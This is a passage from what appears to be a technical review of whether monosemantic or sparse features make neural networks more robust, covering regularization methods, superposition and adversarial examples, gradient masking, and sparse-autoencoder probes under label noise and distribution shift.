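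Any real gains have a simpler explanation. All three methods hide a neuron's signal when it stands out most. This is like dropout aimed at the most extreme activations, and it could stop a network from relying too much on a few neurons. MEmeL would also suppress neurons that fire rarely and at random, since they too score highly on the Monosemantic Scale.

### The same idea in pretraining

In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) moved on to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of general text. They worked with Pythia, a family of language models that researchers often use to study the effects of size, and trained each model for a tenth of the usual number of steps.

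In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, Reverse Deactivation lowered accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, from 64.3% to 44.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the method's assumption that a neuron's strong response is useful, which is often false early in training. If the response is a mistake, the training signal points the other way and the method can make the neuron more extreme.

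They replaced it with L2E, which adds a penalty to the loss for the 2% of neurons with the highest scores in two middle layers. L2E did lower the scores. The table shows the relative change in average accuracy on three question-answering tests, compared with ordinary training. The prompts contained either zero or five worked examples. One baseline used dropout at a rate of 0.2.

| Pythia model | Dropout, no examples | L2E, no examples | Dropout, five examples | L2E, five examples |
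| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million parameters | −0.4% | +2.3% | +0.4% | +4.7% |
| 410 million | +1.7% | +1.7% | −0.2% | +1.3% |
| 2.8 billion | +0.8% | +1.9% | +0.2% | +1.0% |

The dropout baseline is a useful control for generic regularization, and L2E usually beat it, but Wang and colleagues tried only one dropout rate. Dropout also mostly helps against overfitting. These models saw only a fraction of the available text, so they had little chance to overfit, and regularization was never a very likely explanation for gains in this setting.

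The choice of tests is a bigger problem. One of the three is ARC-Challenge, whose questions usually have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. All the models in this comparison scored between 16.8% and 24.2%, so a rise from 17% to 19% only brings a model closer to the score from guessing. The other two tests are more informative, and L2E beat ordinary training in 11 of 12 comparisons on them, by up to 3.3 points.

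On ARC-Easy, where the questions are easier and the models score well above chance, L2E did worse in five of six comparisons, by up to 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that monosemantic neurons act as a kind of rote memory, which helps with easy questions and gets in the way on hard ones. But the models scored below chance on the hard questions, so it's about as likely that L2E helps on some tests and hurts on others for unrelated reasons.

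They also tested the score. For each model size, they used probes to find the 10 neurons that best predicted a feature such as "this text is Python code". These neurons usually had higher scores on text with the feature than without it, and higher scores than randomly chosen neurons. So the score picks up some neurons with a clear meaning. It would be more reassuring to find that most of the highest-scoring neurons have a clear meaning.

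### Encouraging monosemanticity in preference training

*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) argues that comparing models of different sizes is unreliable because the models also differ in their data and training. When Yan and colleagues estimated monosemanticity from the weights and biases of several GPT-2-style models, they found no consistent relationship with size.

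They instead looked at what happens inside a model during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. They estimated that DPO made the early layers of GPT-2 models more monosemantic, and took this as a reason to encourage monosemanticity further.

Their method, DecPO, adds a decorrelation penalty to DPO:

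‖ZZᵀ − I‖²

where the rows of Z are a layer's normalized activations on different inputs, I is the identity matrix, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero if the activations for any two inputs are at right angles.

As a control, they trained with an L1 penalty on the activations, a standard way to make them sparse. They used three Llama models and three datasets, covering toxic text, positive reframing of negative situations, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-3.5 judged the responses. In the toxicity test, a response passed if it continued a toxic prompt harmlessly without refusing. Higher scores are better.

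| Test | Model | DPO | DPO with L1 | DecPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | Llama-2 base | 44.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| | Llama-2 chat | 30.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| | Llama-3 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| Rethinking | Llama-2 base | 45.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| | Llama-2 chat | 69.5 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
| | Llama-3 | 78.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-2 base | 11.1 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| | Llama-2 chat | 68.0 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
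| | Llama-3 | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

DecPO beat DPO in all nine comparisons, by 7.5 points on average. The L1 penalty gained only 0.6 points on average and did worse than DPO in four of the nine. So sparsity, at least at the strength tested, doesn't account for DecPO's gain.

The individual differences are less certain. The toxicity scores are all whole percentages, so the test may have used only about 100 prompts. If so, the 12-point gain for the Llama-2 base model has a standard error of about 7 points. DecPO also applies its penalty to a single layer, and the results depended heavily on which one. The best layers were in the middle of the model for toxicity and near the start for rethinking. If Yan and colleagues chose the layers by their test scores, that choice accounts for some of the advantage.

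### Did decorrelation make the neurons monosemantic?

DecPO's penalty probably doesn't encourage monosemantic neurons. Its value depends only on the dot products between activations, which stay the same when a rotation mixes all the concepts across all the neurons. It pushes the representations of different texts apart, which is a different goal from giving each neuron one meaning.

Yan and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence. First, DecPO increased the variance across a layer's activations, which they use as a proxy for sparsity. But variance depends on scale, so doubling every activation would quadruple the variance without setting any more activations to zero. Second, they list words linked to the most prominent direction in several layers. In the last layer of the model trained on toxicity data, these words include "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked", which share a theme.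 To show that DecPO produced the theme, they would need to list the words for ordinary DPO as well and find them less coherent.

Their own explanation for the gains doesn't require monosemanticity. DPO can overfit when there are few preference pairs, because it keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses and may use superficial cues to do it. More varied representations could make the model rely less on these cues.

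One DecPO result doesn't fit ordinary regularization, though. A regularizer usually makes a model fit its training data less well; the non-negative loss, for example, lowered training accuracy. But DecPO produced a wider gap between preferred and rejected responses than DPO did, on both training and evaluation data. The penalty seems to have helped the model learn the preferences, not just kept it from overfitting to them.

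### How can both directions help?

| Method | Intended change | Measure | Where it acts | What improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selectivity penalty, negative α | Less monosemantic | Class selectivity | All convolutional layers | Clean and corrupted pictures |
| MEmeL | Less | Monosemantic Scale | Four middle layers of BERT | Language tests after fine-tuning |
| L2E | Less | Monosemantic Scale | Two middle layers | Some tests after pretraining |
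| DecPO | More | Decorrelation between inputs | One layer | Responses after preference training |
| NCL | More | Semantic consistency | The projector's output | Mainly accuracy with wrong training labels |

The different measures may explain most of the apparent contradiction. Leavitt and Morcos's less selective networks used more independent directions in their early layers. DecPO's penalty also pushes a network to use more directions, since the activations for 100 texts can all be at right angles only if they span 100 dimensions. So both methods may have spread information more widely, although one was meant to reduce monosemanticity and the other to increase it. MEmeL also makes a network depend on more neurons, because it hides the one that stands out. This is speculative, but researchers could check it by computing each network's effective dimension before and after the intervention.

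The best level of monosemanticity may also depend on the network and the task. Increasing it would then help networks that start below their best level, and reducing it would help those that start above. In ResNet-18, clean accuracy peaked at a selectivity of about 0.22. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best level also depends on the stage of training, and is lower in pretraining than in fine-tuning, but their own gains on GLUE came from reducing monosemanticity in fine-tuning. This explanation is hard to refute unless somebody predicts the best level in advance.

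Generic regularization could account for MEmeL's gains, which are small and partly appear in the naive versions too. It doesn't explain the selectivity penalty's results well, since reversing the penalty's sign didn't help, and the dropout and L1 controls are evidence against it for L2E and DecPO. But none of the teams compared its method with carefully tuned weight decay. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more than the baseline, which could produce small gains whether the method raises or lowers monosemanticity.

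MonoLoss would allow a fairer test, because its penalty can take either sign and doesn't use class labels. Researchers could train the same network with λ positive, zero and negative. They could also train a control with the similarities between pictures shuffled, so that the penalty rewards meaningless groupings. For each network, they would measure accuracy with wrong labels and with corrupted pictures, along with the share of zeros and the effective dimension. Monosemanticity would be the best explanation if robustness rose and fell with λ while the share of zeros and the effective dimension stayed about the same, and the shuffled penalty had no effect on robustness. If the shuffled penalty helped just as much, the improvement would come from adding an extra term to the loss.

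## Does superposition make networks easier to fool?

Superposition makes small artificial networks easier to fool with adversarial inputs, and a simple mechanism explains why. This is the best evidence that how a network represents its features affects its robustness. The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. The mechanism also depends on how much features overlap, so it gives no reason to expect that aligning features with individual neurons would improve robustness.

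### How small changes add up

If a layer represents features as overlapping directions, the reading for feature j is

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction (with length 1), and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is the interference. On ordinary inputs few features are present, so it's usually small enough for a threshold to remove. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that an attacker can instead change many features at once so that all the terms push the same way.

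Suppose that the "dog" direction has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 100 other directions, and that the network ignores readings below 0.3. If a picture has no dog but two of the other features at full strength, the dog reading is 0.2, which the network ignores. Now take a picture with none of these features and raise all 101 of them by 0.05. The dog reading becomes

0.05 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.55

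and the network detects a dog. Without overlap, the same change would give a reading of 0.05.

Overlap makes this attack 11 times as strong because the limit applies to each feature separately. If the limit applied to the total length of the change instead, the best attack would be only √(1 + 100 × 0.1²), or about 1.4, times as strong as without overlap. Randomly raising or lowering each feature by 0.05 typically moves the dog reading by only about 0.07, far below the threshold.

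A rotation leaves all these dot products unchanged. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues prove in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) that two linear networks whose hidden layers differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. So a network with perfectly monosemantic neurons can be as easy to fool as one with thoroughly mixed neurons.

### Toy models with more features than dimensions

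Elhage and colleagues first tested the idea in their toy networks, which compress features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. They increased superposition by making the features sparser, and used the weights to calculate damaging changes to the inputs, limited to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

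Gorton and Lewis repeated this with 100 features, 20 hidden units and 30 levels of sparsity. They mainly used a more standard attack, which computes the gradient (how the error responds to small changes in the input) and takes one step in the direction that increases the error fastest. Vulnerability again rose with superposition. When they used attacks like those of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

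These experiments kept the width fixed, but the data became sparser and the networks learned more features. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser data should make attacks look weaker, because more ReLUs are off and block the gradient. That's reasonable, but it doesn't separate the effect of overlap between features from the effect of having more features.

The 0.99 correlation is also less impressive than it sounds, because networks with more features per dimension will tend to amplify attacks more almost by definition. Ignoring the ReLU and the bias, the network multiplies its input by WᵀW, where W is its weight matrix. Gorton and Lewis measure features per dimension as the sum of the squared weights divided by 20, which is exactly the average factor by which WᵀW stretches changes that reach the hidden layer.

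A temporary drop in vulnerability is better evidence for interference. It occurred when the features were arranged in opposite pairs, where raising one feature lowers the reading of the other and the ReLU removes the negative value. The networks still had more features than dimensions, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

### More classes than dimensions

Stevinson and colleagues used a classification task in which the input lists the evidence for each class and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. This makes it easy to tell whether an attack fools the network or really changes the answer. A linear network compresses the evidence x into h = Ax, and its score for class c is w_c · h. To make class t overtake class s, an attacker adds a change δ that raises

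(w_t − w_s) · Aδ

For a given length of δ, the increase is largest when δ points along Aᵀ(w_t − w_s). Attacks that followed the gradient ended up close to this direction, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97.

The best attack can be odd, as this small example shows. Suppose a network represents boats as (1, 0), dogs as (0, 1) and lamps as (0.71, 0.71), halfway between them. Stevinson and colleagues use these three directions in an example, and the scores below follow from them.

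| | Boat | Dog | Lamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence before the attack | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Score before | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Score after | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.98 |

The evidence still clearly favors a boat, but the network outputs "lamp", mostly because the attacker added evidence for a dog. This change has a length of 0.37. If each class had its own dimension, the attacker would need a change of length 0.71, which would make the evidence for a lamp as strong as the evidence for a boat. This explains why none of 1,000 attacks succeeded when Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes.

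They also varied the number of classes and dimensions. The table gives accuracy (%) under attack.

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition drives the vulnerability, because accuracy falls along each row while the width stays the same. But the number of classes also rises along each row, and that matters by itself. Even with one class per dimension, accuracy was 6.7 points lower with five classes than with two. The number of classes is unlikely to explain most of the fall, since accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but 11.1% with eight classes in two. However, that comparison also changes the width. Any change in the number of classes per dimension requires changing either the number of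 classes or the width.

A cleaner test would fix both numbers and change only how the directions are arranged. Stevinson and colleagues came close by forcing one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class. This shows that attacks exploit overlap, but it doesn't show that the whole network became harder to fool. The remaining classes had one fewer dimension to share, so they may have overlapped more.

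### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They compressed the representation to 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the scores for the ten classes. The average absolute cosine between class directions was 0.61 with two dimensions and 0.12 with ten.

When the overlap was large, it predicted the attacks well. An attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car also raises or lowers the scores of other classes, such as ships and horses. The correlation between these changes and those predicted from the class directions was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten.

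But reducing the overlap barely made the classifiers more robust:

| Dimensions | Clean accuracy (%) | Under attack (%) | Corrupted pictures (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 57.6 | 11.5 | 50.2 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 12.9 | 66.5 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 74.8 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 13.8 | 77.2 |

Accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points, and as a share of clean accuracy it fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues take the flat results as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a side effect of low capacity. But the results also suggest that overlap in this layer isn't the main reason these classifiers are fragile. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't control. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it's necessary. If a network has several weaknesses, fixing one may not help much, because an attacker can use another.

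They found a similar pattern without narrowing the last layer. Stronger weight decay cut the number of dimensions that captured 95% of the variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual attack patterns rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So a regularizer that helps with wrong labels might increase the overlap that adversarial attacks exploit. They don't report how often the attacks succeeded in this test.

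Passing activations through an SAE doesn't seem to remove an attack either. In a preliminary experiment, Stevinson and colleagues took pictures that a CLIP model classified correctly before an attack and wrongly after it, then replaced one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction. Accuracy on the attacked pictures rose from zero to only 1% or 2% at three of the four layers tested. At the last layer it reached 11%, but accuracy on the original pictures fell to 86%. The attacks weren't designed to get past the SAE, and attacks designed to do so would probably be even more successful.

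### Does robustness produce monosemanticity instead?

Adversarially trained networks often have neurons that are easier to understand. Robustness may therefore produce monosemanticity, much as adversarial training made units more class-selective in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments.

Gorton and Lewis also trained toy networks on equal parts clean and attacked inputs, which lowered the number of features per dimension. The data had the same sparsity as before, so sparsity can't explain the change. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar effect, but superposition disappeared completely only when the attacks were as large as 80% of the input's length.

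To study a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. They couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used the reconstruction error of SAEs as a proxy. At the same sparsity, SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks with less error. Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of any cause other than less superposition. Another possible cause is that robust networks ignore fine detail in pictures, which could make their activations simpler and easier to reconstruct, however much their features overlap.

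They conclude that causation runs both ways, at least in toy models. But adversarial training doesn't change robustness alone, and Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found an important side effect. Elimadi replicated the fall in superposition in the same kind of toy network and showed that the adversarially trained networks had dropped more features. That suggests a common cause:

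- adversarial training → fewer fragile features → more robustness
- adversarial training → fewer fragile features → less superposition

If this is right, the overlap could fall without contributing to the robustness at all.

Elimadi's results are weaker than they first appear. Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels from the range in which adversarially trained networks drop more features, which partly explains why the results are consistent across them. In a second experiment, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak, and adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones every time. But the attack size works out at roughly 0.9 to 1.4, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could easily erase or fake any weak feature, so keeping them had little benefit.

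Adversarial training also doesn't always reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate a network's effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is SAE unit i's share of the total activation. If 100 units are equally active, F is 100. If one unit accounts for nearly all the activation, F is close to 1. Superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

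In several kinds of network trained on small images, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value when the task had only two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% when the task had ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the later layers grew to as much as four times the original.

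Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks add features when they have the capacity for them and drop features when they don't. So a network can become more robust while its superposition increases, which is hard to reconcile with the view that superposition is the main source of vulnerability.

However, F may have increased partly because the test pictures changed. For their statistical tests, they combined measurements on clean and attacked pictures, and they used stronger attacks on the networks trained against stronger attacks. Gorton and Lewis found that attacks can activate more SAE units. In the last stage of ResNet-18, a strong attack increased the average number of active units from 126 to 351. F also depends on how well the SAE identifies features, and it doesn't measure whether each neuron has a single meaning.

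### When sparse networks only look robust

Most adversarial tests follow the gradient. If the gradient is zero or misleading, the test misses damaging changes, and the network looks robust. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients.

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao et al., 2019) replaced the ReLUs in a network with a function much like the SAE's TopK step. In each layer, the function keeps the largest values, which make up a fixed share of the total number, and sets the rest to zero. The resulting networks appeared to resist adversarial attacks.

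Suppose two units have values of 1.00 and 0.99 and the layer keeps only the larger. The gradient passes only through the first unit, so it contains no information about the second. Yet if the second rose by 0.02, the layer would switch off the first and pass on a completely different signal. In a layer with thousands of units, a tiny change in the picture can cause many such switches. The gradient is accurate only until the first switch, so following it can lead an attack in a useless direction.

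In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked k-winners-take-all and 12 other defenses from major conferences. They got past all 13, and accuracy fell far below what was originally reported. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that their attack on k-winners-take-all used 400 steps and improved the gradient estimate by averaging, which smooths out the jumps and reveals the overall slope. Most of the apparent robustness had come from weak original tests.

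The same error can occur when researchers combine such a defense with adversarial training. If the attack used in training can't find damaging changes, the network never learns to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues found that many combined defenses were less robust than adversarial training alone.

Any method that adds zeros can lead to this mistake. The gradient can't pass through a ReLU that is off, and most of NCL's ReLUs are off for any given picture. An SAE with a TopK step has both the zeros and the sudden switches. If sparse features did better against a standard attack, we would need further tests to tell whether the network had become harder to fool or the attack had become worse at finding the network's mistakes.

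Researchers can check by adding attacks that don't use gradients, or by replacing the TopK step with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. They should also count the network as correct on a picture only if none of the attacks fools it, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends. If two attacks each fool the network on a different half of the pictures, its accuracy is 50% under either attack but 0% against an attacker who can choose between them.

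Gradient masking can't explain the gains that Zhang and colleagues reported under Gaussian and uniform noise, because random noise doesn't depend on the gradient.

### Beyond adversarial inputs

Interference probably matters less for ordinary corruptions, because random changes rarely all push in the same direction. In the dog example, overlap raised the typical error from random changes by about 40%, which might explain a small gain in robustness under pixel noise. But effects like blur and snow don't alter features independently, so this explanation may not extend to them.

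Stevinson and colleagues' results also suggest that overlap has little effect on how much accuracy classifiers lose when pictures are corrupted. Accuracy on corrupted pictures was between 85% and 87% of clean accuracy at every width, even though the overlap between class directions in the last layer fell by about four-fifths.

Even for adversarial inputs, it isn't clear how common the mechanism is. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that controlled experiments link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that the mechanism's importance in deep networks generally is unresolved. They also note that giving each class its own dimension doesn't show what would happen in a network that still had more features than dimensions.

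None of these experiments tested wrong training labels, the setting where monosemantic features showed the largest gains. With wrong labels, no attacker changes the images, so interference would have to harm the classifier during training. Zhang and colleagues' toy model suggests this is possible, but their monosemantic network also represented fewer concepts. Researchers could test this by training classifiers with wrong labels on representations that have the same features and number of dimensions but different amounts of overlap between features.

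## Do sparse autoencoder features beat well-tuned baselines under noise and shift?

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features usually don't beat well-tuned baselines, at least in language models. If monosemantic features made classifiers more robust in general, probes on SAE features should beat probes on ordinary activations when labels are wrong, examples are few or the test data have changed. In a test on 113 text datasets, SAE probes had no consistent advantage over well-tuned baselines. Google DeepMind got a similar result on harmful prompts, while Anthropic found a modest advantage in some settings.

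### The test on 113 datasets

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a text mentions a "living room". They ran each text through Google's Gemma-2-9B and recorded one layer's activations at the last token (a word or part of a word). They repeated the main tests on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

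For Gemma, they used ready-made SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million units. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 units whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them with an L1 penalty. The selection and the penalty both depend on the axes, so these probes could benefit from a concept having its own unit, unlike a probe trained by plain gradient descent.

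The baselines, which used the raw activations, were logistic regression with an L2 penalty, logistic regression on the principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 10 settings for each. They scored every method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

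If researchers try many SAE probes and report the one with the best test score, it may win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows":

1. Choose the baseline with the highest AUC on validation data, and record its AUC on the test data.
2. Add the SAE probes to the candidates, choose again by validation AUC, and record the new choice's test AUC.
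3. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test set, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The procedure picks the SAE probe for its higher validation score, and the difference in test scores is 0.87 − 0.89 = −0.02. This difference measures what SAE probes would add for someone who already has good baselines.

| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
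| --- | --- | --- |
| Plenty of data | Nothing (up to 1,024 examples) | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; slight loss on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted inputs | Eight datasets with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

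Adding many SAE probes makes the procedure more likely to pick one that did well in validation by luck, which puts SAE probes at a slight disadvantage. But the best SAE probe also did worse than the best baseline when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two directly.

### Wrong labels

With wrong labels, the validation data are corrupted too, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The problem with corrupted validation data is easy to quantify. If the classes are balanced and a share η of the labels is wrong, the measured AUC is

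0.5 + (1 − 2η)(true AUC − 0.5)

At 40% noise, a true AUC advantage of 0.10 shrinks to 0.02. This is smaller than the random error in an AUC measured on about 200 validation examples, which is around 0.04.

This may explain why an early result didn't hold up. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that SAE probes at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. But they couldn't reliably pick the winning method using validation AUC, so they concluded that the wins were probably luck. That isn't quite conclusive, because SAE probes could be better even if nobody could tell in advance. The direct comparison is better evidence, and it also showed no average advantage.

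One result looks more favorable to SAEs. In a sample from CoLA, the grammar test, 25% of the labels were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. On such mislabeled sentences, a single SAE unit that fires on ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than a probe on 128 SAE units, which did so considerably more often than logistic regression.

But the three were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the single unit must have done worse on the correctly labeled ones. A classifier that often disagrees with the labels will look accurate on the mislabeled ones.

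### Harmful prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results on detecting prompts with harmful intent. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safety training). To test the probes under shift, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including jailbreaks new to the probes.

The baseline, a linear probe on all the activations in one layer of Gemma 2 9B's chat version, scored 0.999 on the shifted test. Probes on a single SAE unit couldn't fit the training data. Probes on five or more units did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but worse on the shifted ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had expected. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

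The baseline scored 0.999, which left SAE probes almost no room to do better, so the test can't show whether they help where ordinary probes do poorly. Smith and colleagues had also used SAEs to find and remove misleading cues from the training data, which probably helped the baseline. For example, they noticed that only the harmless prompts included questions.

Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations had an AUC 0.0018 lower than probes trained on the original activations on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on shifted ones. So the SAE had discarded information that barely mattered on familiar prompts but mattered more on shifted ones. Removing information could therefore protect a probe from wrong labels but also make it perform worse under shift.

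Anthropic's results were more favorable to SAE features. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize harmful prompts about bioweapons. The baseline was logistic regression on raw activations, with an L2 penalty tuned on validation data. SAE features did about as well or slightly better on artificial prompts, but raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. SAE features had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encoded as strings of characters, scoring 0.96 against the baseline's 0.90.

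The SAE features did best when Bricken and colleagues took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. They also took the maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations, but this makes much less sense for coordinates without a clear meaning. Monosemantic units could have a real advantage here, because the result of taking each coordinate's maximum depends on the choice of axes.

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes do better when they use each feature's maximum activation across all tokens, but a better baseline removes much of that advantage. On 60 of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that these probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. The share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine information from all the tokens, using learned weights.

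Bricken and colleagues also found that SAE features didn't protect their classifier from a misleading cue. One SAE unit responded to instructions about academic formatting, which were more common in harmless training prompts. When the researchers added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, making three versions of each, both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 prompts as harmless.

### Why SAE features fail under shift

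Anthropic's SAE classifier looked good on translated text, but one of Kantamneni and colleagues' best units did much worse on it. On the "living room" task, that unit by itself had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts and 0.64 after they were translated into French. It responded to "living room" in English but not at all to the French phrase.

This unit may well be monosemantic, but its one meaning is an English phrase rather than a kind of room. So a feature with a single meaning can still fail under shift if that meaning is too narrow.

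Misleading units seem to be a smaller problem. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight units by relevance for each of three tasks, then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised AUC under shift by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it.

SAEs can also learn features that are too narrow. In feature absorption, a unit that should represent all words starting with S might represent only the short ones, because other units represent the rest. The SAE can still reconstruct the activations well, but a probe that relies on this unit will miss many words starting with S.

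Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to prevent this by replacing a random 30% of tokens with "..." while training the SAE. With 20 active units, absorption fell in both language models they tested. On Kantamneni and colleagues' eight shifted datasets, average AUC rose by 1.48% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B, but probes on the raw activations still did better.

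This is modest evidence for a causal link, because the features improved and the probes became more robust while the number of active units stayed the same. But masking also exposes the SAE to more varied text, which might help under shift even if it didn't make the units more monosemantic.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied new combinations of familiar concepts, similar to the land birds pictured against water in Waterbirds. They created artificial data with more concepts than dimensions and held back some combinations for the test.

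To find out whether the SAE's encoder or its decoder directions were at fault, they replaced the encoder with an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code for each input separately. The algorithm reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations when it used the true directions, but with the SAE's directions it recovered the concepts little better than the SAE's own encoder did. The main problem was therefore that the SAE had learned the wrong directions.

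These results help the case for monosemanticity. With up to 500 concepts, a classical method could learn the directions well, and a probe on its codes reached 92% on new combinations, versus 83% for a probe on raw activations. But the task was ideal for monosemantic features because the label depended on a single concept. On eight real text datasets, using Gemma-2-2B, the classical method averaged 95.8%, raw activations 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. Those tests didn't involve a shift, so it is unknown whether the nine-point advantage carries over to real text.

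### Why did the SAE do better on pictures?

Zhang and colleagues' SAE gained less than a point on sketches and on stylized and corrupted pictures, so the real disagreement is about its 11-point gain with 90% wrong labels. The two label-noise experiments differ in many ways:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Photographs, 100 classes | Texts, two classes per task |
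| SAE units | 2,048 | About 16,000 in the label-noise test |
| Units the probe uses | All | 128 |
| Wrong labels | Up to 90% | Up to 50% |
| Training examples | Roughly 60 per input | Fewer than one per input for the baseline |
| Baseline | One linear probe, no tuning reported | Logistic regression with a tuned penalty |

Baseline tuning is the most likely explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues' baseline had more inputs than training examples, so it should have been more prone to overfitting than Zhang and colleagues' probe. If SAE features were especially good at preventing overfitting, they should have had a large advantage there, but a well-chosen L2 penalty apparently prevented it just as well. In Wang and Zhang's image experiments, tuning the L2 penalty improved results by more than 17 points at 40% noise.

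The noise levels are more similar than they look. With 100 classes and 90% wrong labels, even a perfect classifier can lower the loss by only 0.144 compared with guessing. With two classes, the limit is the same when about 24% of the labels are wrong, which is well within the range Kantamneni and colleagues tested. The number of classes could still matter in other ways.

The number of SAE units probably isn't the explanation either, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that it made little difference with clean labels. The explanation may be the number of active units. More active units gave better probes with clean labels, so Kantamneni and colleagues used the SAEs with the most active units in their main tests. Zhang and colleagues' SAE also did best on clean labels with many active units, but at 90% noise it did better with few. Choosing SAEs on clean data may therefore have put the SAEs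 at a disadvantage under noise. However, even the chosen SAEs were very sparse. One with 131,000 units had an average of 193 active (0.15%), compared with 12.5% for Zhang and colleagues' SAE.

The SAE's training data may matter too. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on extra biology text, and Zhang and colleagues presumably trained theirs on the same kind of pictures as their probe. Kantamneni and colleagues used general-purpose SAEs. Training on chat data helped Smith and colleagues' SAE, but not enough to match the baseline.

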